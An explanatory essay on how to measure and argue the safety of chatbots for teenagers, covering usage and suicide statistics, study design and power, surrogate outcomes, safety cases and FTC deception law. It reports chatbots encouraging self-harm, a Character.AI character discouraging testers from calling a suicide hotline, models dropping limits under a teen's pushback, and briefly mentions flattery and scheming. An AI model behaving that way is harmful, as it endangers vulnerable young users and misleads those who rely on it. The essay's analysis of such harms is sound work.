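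The average of 15 minutes doesn't show how long the heaviest users spend on ChatGPT. OpenAI also reported that fewer than 2% of teens use ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). If 2% of teenagers used it for three hours every day and everyone else for 11 minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes, yet 20,000 of every million teenagers would be heavy users. In the Aura data from children's devices, average use was 2.37 minutes a day, 13 times the median, according to Contemporary Pediatrics (2026).

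OpenAI offered one figure as evidence that its break reminders work. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article based on a Reuters report, says that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a reminder appeared, the user paused or left within five minutes. But a teenager who had been typing for a long time may have been about to stop anyway. The reminder works very well if only 10% of equally long conversations pause or end within five minutes without it, but does almost nothing if 45% do. OpenAI could measure this by withholding the reminder from randomly chosen accounts for a few weeks.

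### The missing comparison

Harm caused by a chatbot is the difference between what happened to its users and what would have happened to the same people without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers need a comparison group that resembles the users in everything except their use of the chatbot.

Surveys compare users with non-users, or heavy users with light ones, but these groups differ in other ways. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that those who used AI daily had 30% greater odds of at least moderate depression. According to the University of Ottawa, a survey of 39,761 pupils in Ontario found that one in five used AI for emotional support or personal advice, and that these pupils were more likely to have serious emotional problems and to feel isolated. In the JED Foundation's survey, pupils who turned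 to AI when in distress also reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, according to NPR.

We would expect all three results if chatbots made people ill, but also if chatbots were harmless and unhappy people were more likely to use them. A third factor could also cause both the unhappiness and the chatbot use. For example, a boy whose classmates bully him may become depressed and have nobody but a chatbot to talk to. Anne Maheux, who led the studies of children's devices, told NPR that preliminary data suggest the link runs in both directions.

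Some distressed users may also be better off for using a chatbot. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* cites a finding that four in ten teenagers with a major depressive episode in the past year had received no mental health services, so their alternative to a chatbot may be talking to nobody. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked chatbots for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier, and that most had told no one about it. If a chatbot persuaded some of them to talk to an adult, that benefit would not appear in lawsuits or incident reports.

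Suppose 10,000 teenagers talk to a chatbot about suicide, and 100 of them would attempt it if the chatbot did not exist. One chatbot prevents 40 of these attempts but leads 10 other teenagers to attempt suicide, so there are 70 attempts. A worse chatbot prevents 10 and causes 40, so there are 130. Someone who only counts attempts among users would see 70 or 130, and couldn't tell which chatbot reduces attempts without knowing that there would have been 100 without a chatbot.

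### What trials and long-term studies have found

A randomised trial makes groups comparable by assigning people to them by chance. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Four of the eleven authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning use so compulsive that it has bad consequences.

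The best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier than others who had started out equally lonely. They also socialised less and scored higher on dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how much to use it, so the result doesn't show that heavy use caused these differences. For example, a participant who broke up with a partner in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason.

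The study assigned topics and voices at random, so it provides better evidence about their effects. People assigned personal topics ended slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose freely. The voice groups did better than the text group on loneliness, dependence and problematic use, although these advantages shrank with heavier use. These comparisons are weaker because they adjust for how long each person used the chatbot, and the voices themselves made people talk for longer. Adjusting for something the experiment changed can bring back differences between groups that randomisation had removed.

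The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than using no chatbot. Participants were on average less lonely and socialised less after four weeks, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. Participants were about 40 years old on average and used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, so the study provides little evidence about a 14-year-old who talks to a chatbot for three hours at night.

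MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, which reproduces a New York Times article, reports that some people at OpenAI thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The study led to the idea of reminding people in very long sessions to take a break, but the idea made no progress for months. The critics had a point about the finding on heavy users. But a reminder inconveniences users very little, so weak evidence of harm may be enough to justify one.

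A November 2026 trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, comes closer to providing the missing comparison. Researchers randomly assigned 306 people to give up AI for 14 days and 319 to give it up for one day. Loneliness fell more in the first group. If giving up AI had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about three times in 100. Because the groups differed only by chance before the trial, the result is evidence that ordinary AI use makes some people lonelier.

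The two-week study of giving up AI provides limited evidence about safety. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI may have expected to feel better or made a special effort to see friends. The result is an average, so it can't show whether AI helped a few very isolated people cope. A change in loneliness over two weeks also doesn't show what happens to rates of self-harm over a year.

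Other trials have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that an AI system designed to improve well-being did so more than being on a waiting list. That system gave structured support based on psychological research, so the result doesn't show that general-purpose chatbots have the same benefit. People on a waiting list also know that they are getting nothing, which can exaggerate the measured benefit. A fairer test gives the comparison group something else to do every day, as *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did with word games.

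Studies that follow people for longer give mixed results. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tracked more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a single-question measure of emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use had no significant effect on how connected they later felt. A company or its critics could quote this study accurately while leaving out the result that doesn't suit them. The study also didn't assign participants to use chatbots, so some other change in their lives could have produced either result.

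There is even less evidence on adolescents. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This counts against the simple view that chatbots make healthy teenagers ill, but it doesn't rule out harm to a small group. A study that measures average anxiety and depression could easily miss a few teenagers whom a chatbot had pushed into a crisis.

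The review also cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, with higher rates among younger respondents. If their accounts are accurate, chatbots gave an alarming number of bad replies. But the figure doesn't show how many of these adolescents went on to harm themselves, or how many would have done so without the chatbot's encouragement.

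### How many people a study of deaths would need

The outcome that worries parents most is also one of the hardest to study. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 teenagers die by suicide each year, and that a chatbot raises the rate by 10%, to 11. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (this is called 80% power) and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the yearly death rates in two groups of equal size, each group needs about

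*n* = 7.85 × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

person-years, where one person-year means one person followed for one year. The 7.85 comes from the two percentages: it is (1.96 + 0.84)². With rates of 10 and 11 per 100,000, *n* is about 16.5 million.

In 16.5 million person-years, researchers would expect about 1,650 deaths in the group without the chatbot and 1,815 in the group with it, a difference of 165. Chance typically shifts this difference by about 59 in either direction (the square root of the total number of deaths). The expected difference is 2.8 times that variation, just large enough to detect. A study a tenth of that size would usually miss the effect, because the expected difference would be about 16 deaths and the typical chance variation about 19.

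The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 64% of them use chatbots, as Pew found, there are about 13.4 million users and 7.6 million non-users. Collecting 16.5 million person-years among the non-users would take more than two years, during which the companies would replace their models several times. The users would also differ from the non-users in other ways. A 10% increase in suicides among the 13.4 million users would mean about 134 more deaths a year. A company could therefore truthfully say that no study had found an increase in suicides, even if its product was causing more than a hundred a year.

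Studies must be even larger if the danger is concentrated in a few users. Suppose a chatbot doubles the risk of death, but only for the 2% of teenagers who use it most. The average death rate then rises by only 2%, from 10 to 10.2 per 100,000, and detecting that would take almost 400 million person-years in each group. Comparing only these heavy users with similar teenagers who used the chatbot less would take about 235,000 person-years in each group. That is still a large study, but a company with millions of teenage users could supply the participants.

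### Outcomes that stand in for deaths

Because deaths are rare, researchers usually measure a more common outcome that they expect to change along with deaths, so they can study far fewer people. If 20.4% of high school students consider attempting suicide, a study could detect a 10% relative increase in that share with about 6,300 students in each group, compared with the 16.5 million person-years needed for deaths.

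A substitute measure can change while the real outcome doesn't, or the two can change in opposite directions. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave some heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats predict sudden death. A large trial then found that the drugs suppressed the heartbeats but increased deaths.

A statistic on harm can improve while users remain in as much danger as before. When OpenAI introduced alerts to parents, some teenagers may have stopped telling ChatGPT that they were thinking about suicide. The share of users with signs of suicidal planning would then fall, and OpenAI could report a success, although those teenagers were still in danger and had one fewer place to talk about it. Time spent with ChatGPT has the same weakness as a measure. A girl might use it less because she has made friends, or because its replies were dismissive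 and she has moved to an app with no safeguards.

Loneliness is an especially awkward substitute for a measure of harm, because a chatbot can relieve the feeling while leaving a person more isolated. During the month-long study by Fang and colleagues, average loneliness fell, but so did time spent with other people. Whatever caused those changes, a company could present the month as a success, or a critic as a failure, by reporting only one of them.

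Hospital treatment for self-harm is probably a better measure. It is more common than death, more serious than a low mood, and doesn't depend on what a teenager chooses to tell a researcher. But many teenagers who injure themselves never go to hospital. A chatbot that persuaded more of them to get treatment would raise the count, so researchers would also have to ask about untreated injuries.

### What a good harm statistic must state

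OpenAI's figure of 0.15% shows how much a careful reader still needs after a company has published a precise number.

| What to state | In OpenAI's 2025 figure for suicide | What a reader would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | The full rule, with borderline examples |
| Denominator | Users active in a given week | The number of people, and the share over a month and a year |
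| Detector error | A warning that false alarms occur | The share of real cases missed and the share of other users wrongly flagged |
| Age group | All users together | Separate figures for younger teens, older teens and adults, with the error rate of age prediction |
| Trend | None | The same measure at regular intervals, with old and new definitions side by side when the rule changes |
| Comparison group | None | Outcomes among similar people who use the chatbot less, use another version or don't use it |
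| Outside access | Advice and ratings from more than 170 clinicians who worked with OpenAI | Independent researchers who can check the data and publish what they find |

The first five would make the figure a good measure of distress among users. Measuring harm would also require a comparison group and information about what happened to people after they closed the app, which a company can't get from its conversation records.

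A company could make the comparison by running a randomized trial of its safeguards. For three months, it might randomly assign half of the teenagers in a study to the usual teen mode and the other half to a version with memory switched off or a less affectionate tone. With the consent of the teenagers and their parents, independent researchers could compare hospital treatment for self-harm in the two groups. The trial would show whether the change prevented injuries, but not whether either version was better than having no chatbot. The company could repeat the trial when it replaced the model.

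Privacy is a serious obstacle, because these are some of the most sensitive records a teenager can create. But researchers could estimate the detector's errors by reading only a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations, with identifying details removed. To compare injuries, they would need only each participant's group and hospital record. Georgetown Law also asks for independent audits that government agencies can at least review, which would let a regulator check a company's figures without making teenagers' conversations public.

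## Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. It explains how the evidence supports that conclusion and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Without such an argument, a company could have a clean incident record, good test scores and encouraging statistics about its users and still not have shown that its chatbot is safe for teenagers. In a 2007 standard, Britain's Ministry of Defence said that the argument should be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies the same definition to AI.

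### The parts of a safety case

The example in this table concerns alerts to parents, and its figures are invented.

| Part | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the developer wants to establish | When a teenager tells the chatbot about a suicide plan, a linked parent gets an alert within an hour |
| Evidence | Test results, records or analysis | Staff posed as teenagers on 300 linked accounts, and 299 alerts arrived in time |
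| Argument | Why the evidence supports the claim | The staged conversations resemble real ones, and the same software and reviewers handle both |
| Assumption | Something the developer relies on without showing it | Reviewers work as fast at 3 a.m. as they do in the afternoon |
| Defeater | A reason that, if true, would undo a step | The software catches blunt statements, which the staff typed, but misses hints, which teenagers often give |

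A developer who learns of a defeater has to answer it with new evidence, change the product or weaken the claim. Here, the developer could repeat the trial with hints instead of blunt statements. If only 240 of 300 alerts then arrived, it would have to improve the software or claim only that alerts arrive for about four in five such conversations.

A safety case needs an argument connecting test results to a claim about safety. OpenAI's August system card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm with users under 18. In a safety case, OpenAI would also have to explain why a score on hard examples it chose supports a claim about millions of ordinary conversations, and what findings would make it withdraw that claim. Researchers who write about AI safety cases sometimes leave out the argument too. Feakins and colleagues criticise one template in which no argument connects the evidence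 to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack.

### From nuclear plants to AI companies

Safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, according to *Safety Cases* by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins. Feakins and colleagues say Britain formally introduced them in 1965. With safety cases, a regulator can set a goal and make each operator argue that its own plant meets it, instead of giving every operator the same detailed rules. British rail and defence projects now need safety cases too, as do offshore oil and gas installations.

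In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the consultancy Adelard turned the practice of writing safety cases into a method. They drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic to develop diagrams that trace a main claim down through smaller claims to the evidence. By 2014, three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in one of these notations.

AI researchers took up the idea much later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explored it for the most capable models, but noted that it was still largely unclear what such a case would look like. The UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety policies.

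### A worked example: replies that encourage suicide

Suppose that a developer wants to write a safety case about one hazard, replies that encourage suicide, for users aged 13 to 17. Its main claim is that fewer than 3 in 1,000 of their conversations about suicide contain such a reply without an alert reaching somebody who can help. The limit is invented. A real developer would have to defend its choice, partly with evidence of how often such replies lead to harm. The claim rests on five sub-claims:

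1. The developer understands the ways in which its chatbot could encourage suicide.
2. The product recognises teenagers as teenagers.
3. In teen mode, the model replies acceptably, including late in long conversations.
4. When it doesn't, an alert or a person reaches the teenager in time.
5. Monitoring reveals any decline, and somebody acts on it.

To show that it understands the hazard, the developer needs a list of the forms that encouragement of suicide can take. It should write the list with clinicians and check it against court records and interviews with young people who have been suicidal. Instructions are only the most obvious form. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, recalls testing Character.AI, an app whose users talk to chatbot characters. When testers told one character that they wanted help from humans, it replied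 as if offended and discouraged them from contacting a suicide hotline. Some of the app's suicide-themed characters had profiles that advertised skill in "suicide prevention". A filter that looked only for methods of suicide could have missed all of this. The strongest defeater is a form of encouragement missing from the list. For example, a chatbot might never mention death but repeatedly agree with a girl that her family would be happier without her.

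For age recognition, the developer needs error rates measured on users whose ages it has confirmed, with separate figures for those who give a false age or don't log in. OpenAI had published no error rates when its teen mode launched. In *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*, Bonifacic (2026) wrote only that the company "will attempt" to enrol all young users automatically. The strongest defeater is that age prediction may work worst for suicidal teenagers. Since OpenAI's system relies partly on topics and times of day, it probably recognises a 16-year-old who asks about algebra at 4 p.m., but it may classify one who talks about insomnia and despair at 3 a.m. as an adult. If the system recognises 97% of all teenagers but only 80% of suicidal ones, the developer should use 80% in this safety case.

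Evidence about the model's replies has to include long conversations in which the teenager argues back. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), researchers at Vals AI and Stanford University simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. They wrote 983 variants of 106 scenarios, which let them compare different responses by the teenager in the same situation. When the teenager pushed back against an answer, failures to respect limits on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points. This pattern held for more than 80% of the chatbots. The chatbots had no special instructions about teenagers, and the figures don't cover suicide, so they can't serve as a failure rate for ChatGPT's teen mode. But they are a good reason for a developer to test what happens after the first answer. The strongest defeater is that real teenagers may take conversations in directions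 that the testers didn't foresee and their software didn't generate.

To support a claim about parental alerts, the developer would have to stage crises on many linked accounts and report how many alerts arrived, how quickly, and what parents did next. *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, by Brinsa, describes a small test of this kind, run in October 2026 by the campaign group behind *Safety Not Found*. The group linked four ChatGPT accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old in a different country, to parent accounts. The British and Irish parents received a warning within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, but the American and Canadian parents had received nothing at least five days after testing ended. OpenAI blamed missing alerts in another test on a delay of several hours, but that probably doesn't explain these, because the group had waited at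 least a day after linking the accounts. With only four accounts, though, the share of such crises that trigger an alert could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%.

The strongest defeater for alerts is that most teenagers may have no linked parent, so even perfect software would alert nobody about them. Alerts may also fail in the same conversations as the chatbot's replies. Suppose the chatbot encourages suicide in 1% of conversations about suicide, and alerts miss 20% of crises. If these failures were independent, both would happen in 0.2% of those conversations. But the model and the alert software may both miss a plan that a teenager only hints at, so both failures could happen in as many as 1% of those conversations.

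To monitor a model, the developer needs regular samples of real conversations, a failure rate at which it will act, and a named person with the authority to withdraw the model. Even a diligent company may be slow to notice a decline. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 conversations about suicide contains an encouraging reply, and that reviewers read 1,000 such conversations a week. If an update doubles the rate, they will find about two a week instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. They would need about ten weeks of samples to have a better than 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The model may be replaced before then, as ChatGPT got a new model seven weeks after its teen mode launched.

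The strongest reason to doubt a safety case that relies on monitoring is that a company may see a warning sign and continue anyway. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite worse results in simulated conversations about self-harm. That may have been the right decision, but writing a safety case beforehand would have required OpenAI to decide how large a drop should stop a release before anyone knew the result.

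### How misjudged age limits the claim

Suppose teenagers have 100,000 conversations about suicide with this chatbot in a year, 90,000 of them in teen mode. The other 10,000 are in the adult product, which encourages suicide more often and doesn't alert parents.

| Invented figures | In teen mode | In the adult product |
|---|---:|---:|
| Conversations about suicide | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| With a reply that encourages it | 450 (0.5%) | 500 (5%) |
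| Of these, no alert reaches anyone | 180 (40%) | 500 (100%) |

The rate of failure is

*a* × *t* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *d*,

where *a* is the share of conversations in teen mode, *t* and *d* are the rates of encouraging replies in teen mode and in the adult product, and *m* is the share of bad conversations in teen mode that trigger no alert. Here it is 680 in 100,000, or 6.8 in 1,000, which is more than twice the limit of 3.

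Misjudged age accounts for 500 of the 680 failures. Even if the developer eliminated every encouraging reply in teen mode, the rate would still be 5 in 1,000, and the main claim would still be false. Raising age recognition from 90% to 98% would bring the rate just below 3 in 1,000 without any improvement to the model. Cutting the rate of encouraging replies in the adult product from 5% to 1% would also be enough, and it would protect suicidal adults too.

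A weak sub-claim also limits confidence in the whole argument. If all five sub-claims have to be true and a reviewer is only 60% sure of the one about age, the reviewer can't be more than 60% sure that all five are true. Even if each sub-claim were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all five were true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The main claim might still be true for another reason, but the safety case wouldn't have established it.

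### Writing one for an open-ended product

A safety case covers a particular use in a particular setting, but a general-purpose chatbot is not confined to one use or setting. Its hazards are also too varied to list in full. *CR4T* (2026), which presents a system that rewrites unsafe replies to adolescents, acknowledges that its categories do not cover every risk in adolescents' conversations. A developer also cannot exclude a use by forbidding it. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) describes mental health use of general-purpose chatbots as inevitable, even where disclaimers say that the chatbot is not a therapist. A safety case that covered only homework would therefore leave out conversations that the developer knows will happen.

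One solution is to argue hazard by hazard. The case about suicide would be one of a set that also covered sexual role-play, emotional dependence, delusions and other kinds of dangerous advice. Somebody would also have to check the cases against each other. For example, saved memories might help a chatbot recognise a crisis that builds up over weeks but also deepen a lonely teenager's attachment to it. A complete set would support a claim about each listed hazard. For unlisted hazards, the developer could argue only that it would notice and fix new problems quickly, and some teenagers might be harmed before it did.

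The developer can also publish what the safety case leaves out. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety policy and first risk report, proposes that future reports include a section called "Risks Not Considered". A chatbot company could add such a section to a safety case about teenagers, stating that the case does not cover delusions, voice conversations or teenagers whom the chatbot mistakes for adults. A school could then see what it still had to ask about. But a company could exclude so much that its claim became nearly worthless. If the suicide case excluded long conversations and teenagers mistaken for adults, it might be sound but cover few of the teenagers in most danger.

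### Character.AI's removal of open-ended chat for minors

A developer can instead restrict the product until it is easier to argue that it is safe. Character.AI admitted users aged 13 and over and, according to Harrison Dupré, claimed that its platform was safe for them. In October 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer III sued the company, alleging that it had caused his death. Setzer, who was 14, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with its characters. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that the company first limited them to two hours a day and planned to lower the limit until the ban took effect by 25 November.

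In a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *After a death and lawsuits, Character.AI will ban teens from speaking* (2025), Character.AI explained the ban by citing questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". If that concern is justified, no test of single replies could have shown that the chatbot was safe for teenagers, because they can become dependent on it even if every reply follows the rules.

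Feakins and colleagues describe eliminating a hazard as the first line of defence, which engineers try before making it rarer or less severe. Character.AI offered minors "Stories", a form of interactive fiction, instead of open-ended chat (Silberling, 2025, *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*). If a story has a fixed set of choices, testers can read much more of what a teenager might see than they could with open-ended chat.

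The ban made age recognition more important, because a minor whom Character.AI mistook for an adult could still use the full chatbot. According to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, the company's chief executive said that less than 10% of its about 20 million monthly users reported being under 18. That figure excludes minors who claimed to be adults. EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* explains that the company at first estimated age from the type of character a user chose to chat with. A 15-year-old who chose the same types of character as adults could presumably pass this check.

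Removing one hazard can also create another. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several families suing Character.AI, welcomed the ban but told Fortune that the company had not addressed the psychological effect of suddenly cutting off young people who had become dependent on its characters. These users had less than four weeks' notice. A safety case for the ban would have needed a sub-claim about how they would cope.

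Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). The company was also facing lawsuits from families, so the bankruptcy does not show that the ban ruined it. But the bankruptcy is unlikely to encourage competitors to adopt similar bans.

Restricting a general-purpose chatbot to a narrow task would make it a different product. OpenAI could offer teenagers a mode that helps only with homework, which would probably make long, intimate conversations rarer. But a teenager could still say he wanted to die while asking for help with chemistry, and the model would have to respond well.

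### Bias and paperwork

Engineers disagree about whether safety cases improve safety. Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, uses the term to mean an argument for why a system is safe. Critics worry that people who write such an argument will suffer from confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Habli and colleagues defend safety cases against some of the criticisms by Leveson and others but accept that this one is credible.

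The best-known example is Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. All 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had ignited on a hot pipe, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who had led the official inquiry. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, found that the safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". It also found that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They relied on that record instead of using the safety case to check whether the aircraft was safe.

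MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* attributes the loss of RAF Nimrod XV230 partly to the use of safety cases, which it says created a "culture of paper safety" where people write elaborate arguments instead of making the system safe. But the Nimrod Review, in a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concluded that a skilful and careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The Review therefore supports good safety cases, but it also gives strong reason not to trust a safety case merely because it exists.

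A developer can reduce confirmation bias by paying a separate team to look for defeaters, which are reasons the safety argument might fail, and publishing what they find. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) use a method called Assurance 2.0, in which a safety case sets out the argument for safety, its defeaters and the doubts that remain. They also warn of a newer kind of paper safety, in which companies under pressure to release products quickly may use AI to write documents that look coherent but that nobody at the company understands. They suggest testing whether the person who approves a release can explain the argument, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They worked through two scenarios and designed such tests, but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

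Nobody has good data on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues call the evidence for their value "poor", since it consists mainly of interviews, literature reviews and accounts of individual projects. A proper comparison would require a company to run the same expensive project twice. The main alternative to safety cases is a set of detailed rules, such as a requirement to show a hotline number whenever a user mentions suicide. Inspectors can easily check a rule like that, but it would not help a suicidal user who never uses the word.

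### Greenblatt's alternative

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who writes about catastrophic risks from powerful AI, wants companies to publish risk reports instead of safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that researchers who have to show that a model is safe will think less clearly about whether it is. He expects this problem to be worse at AI companies, because they would probably release the model even if they couldn't make a good safety case. A risk report would collect the important evidence for and against the model's safety, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Independent experts would review it and comment in public.

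Greenblatt also sets out a good counterargument, which is that the burden of proof should be on developers and that they can hide unfavourable evidence or not look for it. If the public expects a safety case and a company can't produce one, the natural conclusion is that it should stop. But if the public expects only a report on risks, a company can avoid looking for them and then say it has found no compelling evidence of danger. Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that a weak or missing safety case would lead anyone to act.

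Greenblatt's doubt applies less to chatbots used by teenagers. A company that tells parents its product is safe has already made a claim, and a court or regulator can demand its reasons. A risk report alone wouldn't supply them, because it may not include a conclusion about the level of risk. Greenblatt does allow for a safety case inside the risk report, where outsiders could criticise it. That would suit a teen mode, because the outsiders would also see evidence that the company's argument left out.

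### Starting before release

In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and they update it until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers have borrowed the safety case without this feature, which they consider the most important. Most work on AI safety cases concerns a finished model about to be released, and the developer argues that the model is safe because tests have not found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where confidence in an aircraft comes from engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test flights are only one part of the argument. Habli had earlier helped to dismiss the complaint that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but he and his co-authors now find something close to that among AI researchers.

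A developer that began a safety case for teenagers at release would ask whether the model encourages suicide. A developer that began earlier could ask whether to train the model on users' ratings at all, since a distressed user may give a higher rating to a reply that agrees that life is hopeless. It could also decide whether teenagers need saved memories, and keep a hazard log of each danger and the person responsible for managing it. British safety regulation also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means a company must keep reducing a risk until the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If switching off memory for teenagers would prevent some crises and make homework help only slightly worse, a developer that left it on would struggle to meet this requirement.

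The criticism is persuasive, but Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with an example and offer no data showing that it prevents more harm. They also acknowledge that some of the AI researchers they criticise briefly discuss earlier stages of development. A small company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model can't change how that model was trained. It can start its own safety case when it designs the app, but it needs the model's developer to supply one for the model. Barrett and colleagues report that developers do not currently make such safety cases available to customers.

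### Whether any developer has published one for minors

No developer appears to have published a safety case about minors or mental health. Feakins and colleagues list 13 papers and company policies on AI safety cases, and none is about either subject, though they describe the list as illustrative. Most of this work concerns catastrophes. One influential paper on the list defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, so a chatbot that contributed to the deaths of 100 teenagers a year would not be causing one. Feakins and colleagues point out that such definitions leave out psychological harm, which a model might cause by flattering its users.

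AI companies can publish safety cases. Google DeepMind has published one about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and outside researchers have reviewed it. OpenAI has published some of what a safety case for teenagers would need, including its rules for replies to users under 18, test scores and a description of its parental alerts, but it has not combined them into an argument with a stated limit on risk. Without error rates for age prediction, nobody outside the company can replace the invented 90% in the suicide example with a real figure.

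## How much evidence a public safety claim needs

OpenAI can advertise ChatGPT to parents without publishing a safety case. But American advertising law requires it to have evidence for any factual claim in the advertisement, and the more damage a false claim could do, the stronger that evidence has to be.

### The cost of being wrong

A company needs better evidence to say that its chatbot is safe for teenagers than to say that it is good at French verbs. A pupil may lose some marks if the claim about French is wrong, but a false safety claim may lead parents to stop checking on a child who is in danger.

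Suppose that a true safety claim does an amount of good *B*, by leading families to a helpful product, and a false one does an amount of harm *C*. If the claim has a probability *p* of being true, making it does more good than harm on average when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, which means

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, the company only has to be more than 50% sure that the claim is true before making it. If the harm is nine times the good, the company has to be more than 90% sure, and if it is 99 times the good, more than 99%. Nobody can measure the harm and good exactly for a chatbot, but a false claim probably does much more harm when it concerns suicide than when it concerns French verbs.

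The main objection to a very strict standard is that it also stops companies from telling parents true things. In a hypothetical market of 100 chatbots, 80 pose an acceptable risk to teenagers and 20 don't. Under a lenient standard, the makers of 76 acceptable chatbots and 10 unacceptable ones have enough evidence to advertise them as safe. Under a strict standard, the makers of 40 acceptable chatbots and one unacceptable one do. The strict standard prevents nine false claims but also 36 true ones, so it is worthwhile only if a false claim does more than four times as much harm as a true one does good.

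An American appeals court accepted a version of this objection in *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had ordered a pomegranate juice company to have two randomised trials before claiming that its products treated or prevented disease. The court agreed that the company needed at least one trial but rejected the general requirement for two, partly because requiring a second could keep useful, truthful information from consumers.

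The objection is convincing against a demand for proof that nobody could realistically obtain, such as a trial large enough to measure suicides, but much weaker when the demand is for the error rates of age prediction, which OpenAI could measure. A company that can't meet the standard for a broad claim can also make a narrower one it can support.

A good reason to put the burden of proof on the company is that it has most of the evidence. OpenAI can count how often its software mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult, but a parent deciding whether a child may use the product can't do that or test thousands of replies.

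### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC set out its test in 1983, in its *Policy Statement on Deception*. It asks three questions:

1. Is a statement, omission or practice likely to mislead consumers?
2. Would it mislead someone who was acting reasonably in the circumstances? If the company is addressing a particular group, such as teenagers, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
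3. Is it material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or do? The FTC presumes that claims about health and safety are.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone was in fact misled.

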